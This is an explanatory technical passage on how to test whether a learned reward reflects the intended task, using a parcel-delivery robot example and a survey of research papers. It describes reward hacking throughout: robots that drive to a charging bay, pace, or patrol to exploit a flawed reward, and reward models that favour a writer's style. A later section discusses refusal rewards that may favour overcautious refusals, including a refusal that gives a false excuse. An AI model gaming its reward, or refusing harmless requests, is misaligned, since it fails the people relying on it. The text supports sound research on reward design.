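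For the parcel robot, the constraint w > 10 would have the same effect as comparing Shortcut with Patrol. Changing the program's structure can make this constraint unnecessary. Suppose the program gives no reward until the parcel arrives, and then gives w plus 1 for each earlier path step. Expert gets w + 8, Shortcut gets w, and Patrol and Idle get 0. The reward is aligned for every positive w, so the demonstrations no longer have to determine w accurately. This program requires the state to include the number of path steps so far.

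A rule of this kind prevents the failure its author thought of, however few demonstrations there are, but it may allow others. Here, a robot that can pace up and down the path would get more reward than Expert by doing so for as long as possible before delivering.

A constraint can also apply to the policy instead of the reward. In the original warehouse with r2 as a candidate, the minimax-regret policy had a delivery rate below 90%. If we require at least 90%, the best permitted mixture patrols on 10% of runs. The robot patrols as often as the constraint allows because r2 is still a candidate.

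## How to test whether a learned reward reflects the task

Before training a robot on a learned reward or moving it to another warehouse, an engineer needs to check the reward. A good fit to the demonstrations doesn't show that the reward reflects the task, since r3 fits them perfectly. Even if someone supplies the correct reward for every recorded step, measuring the learned reward's average error on those steps isn't enough, because the error can be tiny even if the reward trains a robot that never delivers.

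### Low error, high regret

Suppose r1 is the true reward, and a run ends when the robot delivers or drives into a charging bay. The learned reward is correct except that it gives 20 for entering the bay, where r1 gives 0. If one logged step in 10,000 enters the bay, the average error over the log is 20/10,000 = 0.002. But a robot trained on this reward drives straight to the bay, because 20 is more than the 10 for a delivery. It gets 0 under r1 instead of 10, so its regret is 10.

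In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. They also prove that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret, which they call an error-regret mismatch.

A short calculation shows why both can be true. If every state-action pair makes up at least a share d of the data, an average error of ε limits the error on any single pair to ε/d. The regret of a robot that is optimal under the learned reward is then at most

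$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,d}$$

With 100 states, 4 actions, even coverage and γ = 0.9, the average error has to be below 0.000125 to guarantee a regret below 1. If some state-action pairs are much rarer in the data, the error has to be even smaller, and if a pair never appears, there is no guarantee.

More data helps if it includes the places where the learned reward is wrong. In the example, the robot delivers once the error at the bay drops below 10. A million logged steps of the same kind would include about 100 bay entries, which would probably be enough to correct the mistake. Recordings of an expert who never goes near the bay would not help, however many there were.

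Regularisation, which penalises a policy for moving away from a trusted reference policy, helps only in some cases. Fluri and colleagues show that similar mismatches persist with it. With a common form of the penalty, the trained policy's probability for an answer y is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$, where λ is the penalty's weight. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer 0.1% of the time, and the learned reward is 20 for this answer and 10 for every other answer. If the bad answer's true reward is 0 and the other rewards are correct, the average error on the reference policy's answers is only 0.02. With λ = 1, the trained policy gives the bad answer 96% of the time. With λ = 5, this falls to 0.7%, but the stronger penalty also weakens the effect of correct rewards, so a one-point advantage multiplies an answer's relative probability by only 1.2 instead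 of 2.7.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards learned from comparisons, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It proves that the usual estimate of the weights converges if its error is measured on the kinds of comparisons in the data. But it also proves that, for any number of comparisons above one, there are problems in which a policy that maximises the estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. This happens because an action that people rarely compare can get too high an estimate by chance, and the policy then chooses it.

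The proposed remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of actions with little data. If the data cover the relevant actions well enough, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for n comparisons. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) notes that pessimism is hard to apply to neural networks, because their rewards may have no fixed bounds and estimating their uncertainty is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

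### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

Many experiments judge a learned reward by how well the policy trained alongside it performs. This policy can do well even if the reward is poor, because the reward kept changing during training and only had to correct the policy's current mistakes. A better test is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and check whether that policy accomplishes the task.

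In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues ran this test on rewards learned from simulated preferences between short clips of behaviour. On HalfCheetah, they varied the original policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps, with the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. The clips from the longest training nearly all showed good running, so McKinney and colleagues suspect that the learned reward captured little about how to get from bad running to good.

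McKinney and colleagues also used a small environment in which the agent should stay in one of two connected rooms. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, and the learned rewards were sometimes wrongly high in parts of it. Some new policies did substantially better than the original ones, but almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five reward networks removed these failures with little effect on the original policies. They caution that their environments are simple and that averaging may not work on a larger scale.

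*EvIL* (2024) reports that rewards learned by conventional IRL algorithms consistently failed to train optimal agents from scratch, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. By contrast, in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, new policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so a policy that passes early may still fail with more training.

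A reward can also look worse than it is when judged by the policy trained alongside it. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) learned rewards from Arctic shipping routes. In new cases, the policy trained alongside one reward reached 4.2% of its goals, compared with 8.9% for random movement. A new policy trained on the same reward, once frozen, reached 59.2%. Training on a frozen GAIL discriminator, which only learns to recognise expert behaviour, gave a similar result of 61.7%. Retraining can therefore show that a reward is usable, but not that it captures the purpose of the behaviour.

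The tester must be able to recognise success but doesn't need a true reward function. In the original warehouse, r3 passes this test because its best policy is Expert.

### Changing the environment

The next step is to retrain on the frozen reward in an environment where the expert's behaviour no longer works. Unlike PAGAR's maze experiments, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the reward fixed. In one test, it learns a reward in a maze with an opening on the right, then uses that reward to train an agent in a maze with the opening on the left. In another, it transfers a reward from a simulated four-legged body to versions with disabled or longer legs.

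The result depends on what the tester changes. A pallet on the marked path exposes r3, but a pallet on the open floor doesn't, because the robot can still follow the expert's route. Villin and colleagues found something similar in experiments with sets of environments. When rewards transferred perfectly between all the environments in a set, every method they tried performed about equally well, but as the environments became more diverse, methods that learned from only one increasingly stopped improving.

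A learned reward can also pass a test by luck. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a reward model to predict the true rewards along an expert's runs in a small grid world. The model closely matched the true rewards on those runs but had learned a different rule. When the experimenters added a second goal, the model's scores were wrong but still produced a good policy. The same model would fail in an environment with an object that destroys the goal, because it would reward the agent for going to that object.

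*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proves that a tester who knows the true reward can use just two well-chosen environments to check whether an agent will come within ε of the best possible utility in every environment with the same states. Amin and Singh's procedure needs more environments because it has to identify the reward, whereas this test only checks whether the reward is good enough. Few engineers can run the test on a real robot, because the tester must be able to build any environment and see the agent's entire optimal policy in both test environments, and the agent must be perfectly rational.

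### Distance to a reference reward

Testers can compute EPIC and STARC distances without retraining, but they need a reference reward they trust. Someone who has one could train the robot on it, so these distances are more useful for research on reward learning, where the experimenter knows the true reward, or for checking a learned reward against a slower, trusted one.

The tester also has to decide what distance is acceptable. For the parcel robot, we can measure distance as the angle between two rewards' weights for deliveries and path steps. With r1 as the reference, r4 is 0.6° away and r3 is 11.3° away. A reward that gives path steps a positive weight is aligned up to 5.7°, where Shortcut ties with Patrol. One that gives them a negative weight is aligned up to 7.1°, where Expert ties with Idle. Both limits come from comparing acceptable and unacceptable policies, so the tester must already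 know which policies are acceptable to choose the right cut-off.

### Comparing selected behaviours

Comparing runs directly is often easier. The tester picks some pairs of runs, asks a person which run in each pair is better, and checks whether the learned reward is higher for that run.

Brown and colleagues work out which pairs to use when the human's reward and the robot's reward are weighted sums of the same features. They point out that it isn't enough for the human's best policy to be optimal under the robot's reward, because a bad policy could tie with it. They therefore require every optimal action to score strictly higher than every suboptimal one:

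$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(a)-\Phi(b)\big)>0$$

Here w stands for the robot's weights, and Φ(a) and Φ(b) are the feature totals after an optimal action a and a suboptimal action b. Many of these conditions follow from others, and linear programming can remove the redundant ones. In one grid world, where the agent should reach a green square quickly and stay out of the water, two comparisons were enough.

If we treat each parcel run as a single action, the test depends heavily on the human's reward. If that reward is r1, Expert and Shortcut are both optimal, so the test compares each of them with Patrol and Idle. This is exactly Zhou and Li's condition for alignment, and r3 fails it. If the human's reward is r4, only Expert is optimal, so the test compares Expert with each of the other three runs. r3 passes this version, while r1 fails because it ties Expert with Shortcut. A test of whether the optimal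 policy is right can therefore accept a misaligned reward, such as r3, and reject an aligned one, such as r1.

Brown and colleagues also tested their method in a driving simulator, where they used a simulated person's preferences to build tests for other rewards. The best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 answers. In a pilot study with real human preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

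Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the degree of agreement instead. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, Q is the number they rank in opposite ways, X is the number that only the reward ties and Y is the number that only the person ties. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Potential shaping doesn't affect it, provided runs never end and the behaviours in each pair start from the same distribution over states.

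In the driving example, the reward ranks a car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time above a car that stays parked. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The reward's ranking matches the person's on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small game in which the aim was to spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% with an additional chart. However, the "expert" ranking of 12 runs came from the same measure that the researchers used to judge the trained policies. The study therefore shows that people can use the coefficient, but not how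 well it works with a real expert's inconsistent judgments.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. In the hunger game, coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200. In the racing game studied in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the coefficient was clearly better than guessing only after about 100 preferences. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the coefficient from tuning rewards to learning them. An engineer who trains a reward to agree with a set of comparisons needs new comparisons to test it.

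### The comparison that exposes r3

Suppose the operator ranks Patrol and Idle equally, and also ranks Expert and Shortcut equally. Like the operator, r3 ranks Expert above Patrol and both delivering policies above Idle. But it wrongly ranks Patrol above Shortcut, and it ranks one policy above the other in each of the two pairs that the operator ties. Its coefficient is therefore (3 − 1)/√(4 × 6), or 0.41.

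| Runs in the test | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | −0.22 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| All except Shortcut | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Without Shortcut, r3 and r4 get the same score, so the test can't distinguish the misaligned reward from the aligned one. Shortcut is also the run a careless tester is most likely to leave out, because no demonstration shows it. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of runs, and they got theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. An agent trained briefly on r1 might well find Shortcut.

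A reward can also have a high coefficient and still get the one comparison that matters wrong. If it gets 99 out of 100 comparisons right and there are no ties, its coefficient is 0.98, even if the one it gets wrong is Shortcut against Patrol. To test for alignment, an engineer should look at the coefficient and at every wrong comparison between an acceptable run and an unacceptable one.

### When the demonstrations are written answers

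Language models can learn from demonstrations too. The prompt is the starting state, each word or word fragment is an action, and the finished answer is a trajectory. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, is behaviour cloning.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, learn a reward by training a classifier to distinguish good answers from a model's ordinary ones. If D is the classifier's probability that an answer is a good example, the reward is

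$$r=\log D-\log(1-D)$$

However, people or stronger models usually write the demonstrations, so the classifier can succeed by recognising the author. Suppose the author opens 90% of answers with "Certainly" and the model opens 10% that way. If their answers differ in no other way, the ideal classifier gives answers with that opening a reward of ln 9, or about 2.2, however bad the rest of the answer is.

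Sun and van der Schaar first fine-tune the model on the demonstrations. They then use the fine-tuned model's answers as the good examples and the original model's answers as the bad ones, so both come from closely related models. This reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it, because a fine-tuned model also copies the habits of whoever wrote the demonstrations.

They tested the idea on harmlessness and helpfulness, using demonstrations generated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they generated several answers with the fine-tuned model and used the learned reward to select one. Publicly available reward models gave these answers higher scores than those selected using two classifiers trained directly on the demonstrations. This result fits their explanation but supports it only indirectly, because the comparison doesn't vary authorship and quality separately. A more direct test would be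 to check whether the learned reward scores a good answer in the fine-tuned model's own style above a bad answer in GPT-4's style.

GPT-4 also compared the chosen answers with the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones. On harmlessness, the chosen answers won 68% of comparisons and lost 18%, and on helpfulness they won 93% and lost 3%. Against answers picked by a reward learned from human preferences, they won 42% and lost 23% on harmlessness, but won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness. These judgments can reveal a reward that picks bad answers, but they are not fully independent, because if GPT-4 rates its own style more highly, a reward that merely detects that style will also score well.

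Scoring nonsense with the learned reward is a check that takes less work. *Limitation Learning* (2025) trained GAIL on conversations and then used the reward to score random five-token sequences. Most didn't stand out, but a few meaningless ones scored high. The reward function also gave credit for the mere presence of words and punctuation.

### Refusals and reward accuracy

A common measure of a language model's reward is accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the better answer scores higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead if the test answers differ from those the model produces during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark predicted which reward would train the better model much less reliably than accuracy on prompts like those used in training.

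Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, published at ICLR 2026, report an accuracy of 91.1% for rewards that teach models to refuse harmful requests. They had a language model write refusals to 1,000 requests in each of seven categories, learned a separate reward for each category, and trained the model on these rewards. During training, they adjusted the strength of the reward according to the difficulty of each request.

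The learned rewards scored a demonstration refusal above the model's own reply in 91.1% of cases. This figure measures fit to the demonstrations, since the rewards were trained to make exactly this distinction. The refusals share a format of a few very short reasoning steps followed by a conclusion, so a reward that recognised only this format could also reach a high percentage.

Some of the demonstrations are also poor. In one published example, the model refuses to respond to a claim that rural children are less intelligent than city children, citing a "language barrier" and calling the claim off-topic. A reward function that fits this example has to score a false excuse above a sensible reply.

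The results for the trained models are better evidence, because Cheng and colleagues learned the rewards before training the models on them. On StrongReject, which tests how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, the score for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.41 to 0.89 with the learned rewards and to 0.94 with the adjustment for difficulty. The fully trained model's score on a set of maths problems also rose, from 85.6% to 88.1%, so it had not learned to refuse everything.

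But these tests could still miss a reward function that favours refusing anything that sounds dangerous. Comparing the rewards for a helpful answer and a refusal can reveal this when the request is harmless but looks harmful. XSTest is a benchmark for exaggerated safety behaviour, but Cheng and colleagues report a single refusal rate on it and treat a higher rate as better.

### Checking correctness separately

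Some newer methods explicitly aim for likeness to an expert. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trains rewards to measure how similar a model's behaviour is to that of a target policy. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) scores how expert-like an answer is using designer-chosen features. Evidence that such a reward recognises expert answers shows that it fits the demonstrations. Testing alignment also requires checking whether expert-like answers are good. If the features leave out correctness, the reward can't account for it.

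*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a learned reward by tracking how often the model solves new problems on the first attempt as it trains on that reward. This success rate isn't used in training. If the reward rises but the success rate doesn't, the paper calls the result "reward–task decoupling", which it found more often with rewards that score the reasoning in finer detail. The check can expose a reward that fits the demonstrations without improving answers, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning behind a correct answer is sound.

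*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a separate verifier to check correctness during training. It also trains a classifier to distinguish human answers from model answers that passed the verifier, and uses the classifier's score only for answers that pass. This resembles a parcel-delivery reward that counts path steps only after a delivery. As long as the verifier is reliable, a wrong answer can't be rewarded for sounding human.
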